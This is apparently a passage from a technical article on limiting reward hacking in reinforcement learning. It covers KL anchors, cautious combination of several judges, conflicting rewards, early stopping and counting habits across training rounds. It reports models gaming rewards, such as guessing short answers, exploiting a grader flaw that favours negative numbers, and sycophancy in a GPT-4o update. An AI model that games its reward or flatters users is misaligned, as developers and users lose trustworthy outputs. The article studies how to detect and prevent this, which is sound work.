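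### The cost of an anchor

An anchor holds back a wanted change as much as an unwanted one if both earn the same reward. With β₀ = 0.1, a verbal tic worth 0.01 points rises from 1% to 1.1%, and a slightly clearer way of explaining things, worth 0.05 points, rises from 1% to only 1.6%. A strategy worth a full point rises from 1% to 99.5%, whether it is a correct method or a loophole in the judge. Anchors therefore limit mild improvements along with mild biases, and do little against loopholes that turn a fail into a pass.

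A penalty aimed at one behaviour, such as agreement with false claims, avoids this cost, but developers must know about the behaviour beforehand.

Coste and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning, using a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation. With a single reward model trained on labels that were one-quarter wrong, eliminating over-optimisation required a penalty of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold score. With five reward models combined cautiously, a penalty of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss. In the CRD experiments, a stronger anchor generally gave better-looking pictures but slowed learning. Scaling the anchor by the reward recovered some of the speed.

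### Combining several judges

Besides taking the lowest score, Coste and colleagues tested a second cautious rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance between judges from their average:

reward = mean score − λ · variance of the scores.

Suppose four judges give an answer 1 point and a fifth mistakenly gives it 5. Its average is 1.8, which beats an answer that all five score at 1.5. The variance is 2.56, so subtracting λ times the variance, with λ = 0.5, the value that worked best in the best-of-N tests, lowers the first answer's reward to 0.52. The second answer scores higher under either cautious rule. In best-of-N selection, combining judges improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 75% with noisy labels and up to about 30% without label noise.

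Errors that all judges share pass straight through. If judge i gives a score of quality + b + e_i, where b is a common bias and e_i is the judge's own error, the lowest score is

quality + b + (lowest e_i),

and the variance doesn't contain b at all. Coste and colleagues' five reward models all learned from the same comparisons, so a preference in those comparisons would appear in every one, and in any combination of them. Using judges from different developers helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and leading judges tend to make similar errors. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, likewise cite evidence that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it because their members share systematic errors.

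Judges that measure different things cause another problem, because the policy may improve on the easier measure but not the other. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. The table gives results on held-out problems.

| Reward | Solved in at least one of four attempts | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
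|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Average of the two | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| Lower of the two | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

With three of these rules, the model stopped reasoning and just guessed. Taking the lower score worked for judges of the same quality but failed here, because a long correct solution gets no reward, while a guess is always short and sometimes right. Reducing the weight of brevity to 10% didn't help either, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the weight in groups where every answer is wrong.

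In the last row, the reward is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct but long one, and 1 for a correct and short one. This rule lowered the share of problems solved by about five points and shortened answers by 44%.

To decide which judge takes priority, Li and colleagues train the original model briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the policy least. In their mathematics tests, the other rewards changed the policy 2.8 to 23 times as much as the correctness reward did. They caution that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what developers want. A judge with a faint preference for a phrase might well pass this test, because the phrase would hardly spread in a short run.

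### Stopping early

The simplest way to limit the build-up is to stop training. After ten rounds with a tilt of 0.1, the shift is 1 and the habit is at 2.7%, the same level at which the anchor with α = 0.1 would hold it indefinitely. But stopping limits the habit only until someone trains the model further, because the next round starts from 2.7%.

To decide when to stop training, developers need a measure of quality that is not used in training. The rewards from Plesner and colleagues' small language-model judge kept rising after the score on real tests had peaked, and stopping at the peak would have avoided a drop of about five points in that score.

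In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a much larger loss could have been avoided. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on the average of two rewards, one for correct answers and one for negative numbers. The second imitates a flaw in a grader. Before training, 0.7% of the model's answers were negative, and it solved 14.0% of problems in at least one of four attempts. By the end, 99.9% of its answers were negative and it solved only 2.6% of problems, so it would have done better with no training at all. When trained on correctness alone, the model solved 48.1%.

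Training can still be stopped too late. The CRD comparison reports results from early checkpoints of DiffusionNFT and AWM because reward hacking was less severe there, but two of those results had ImageReward scores far below the original model's.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest test score out of many also exaggerates its quality. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and each solves half the questions on average in a fresh test of 1,000. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the top scorer will appear about three points better than it is. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new questions removes this exaggeration.

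The measure must also not share the judge's preferences. For example, OpenAI's user trials of the sycophantic GPT-4o update relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward. Comparing answers in pairs can make a judge more reliable, but a second judge with the same preferences will still approve of the result.

### Counting features across rounds

Quality scores can miss a habit that does little harm in any single answer. In Wei and Zhang's experiment, the pictures did not become noticeably worse, but the mix of classes shifted against the users' preferences. Wei and Zhang saw the change only because they counted the classes in every round.

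Counts can also give an earlier warning than quality scores. Li and colleagues plotted both during training and found that the rate of short or negative answers rose before correctness fell. They used these measurements only to describe the failure, so the experiment doesn't show how much quality an automatic stopping rule would have saved.

Such counts are best plotted as log-odds. A constant tilt then appears as a straight line from the start, whereas a plot of the habit's share looks flat for many rounds. An effective anchor makes the line level off. On this scale, the 175% increase in "goblin" that OpenAI found after the launch of GPT-5.1 is a shift of about 1.0, the same as ten rounds with a tilt of 0.1 would produce. Five such shifts in a row would take a word from 0.1% of answers to about 14%.

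The samples need to be large. A tilt of 0.1 produces a rise from 1% to 1.6% in five rounds. That rise is about four times its standard error with 10,000 answers per round, but little more than one standard error with 1,000, where it could easily be chance.

Knowing what to count is harder. Developers can track every common word, but if they track 10,000 words and flag each increase of more than three standard errors, chance alone will produce about 13 false alarms per comparison. Counting the flagged words again in a fresh sample would remove nearly all of these. Word counts would still miss habits of tone or argument, such as flattery. Detecting those requires a classifier or a language model, and if that model shares the judge's errors, it may miss these habits too.
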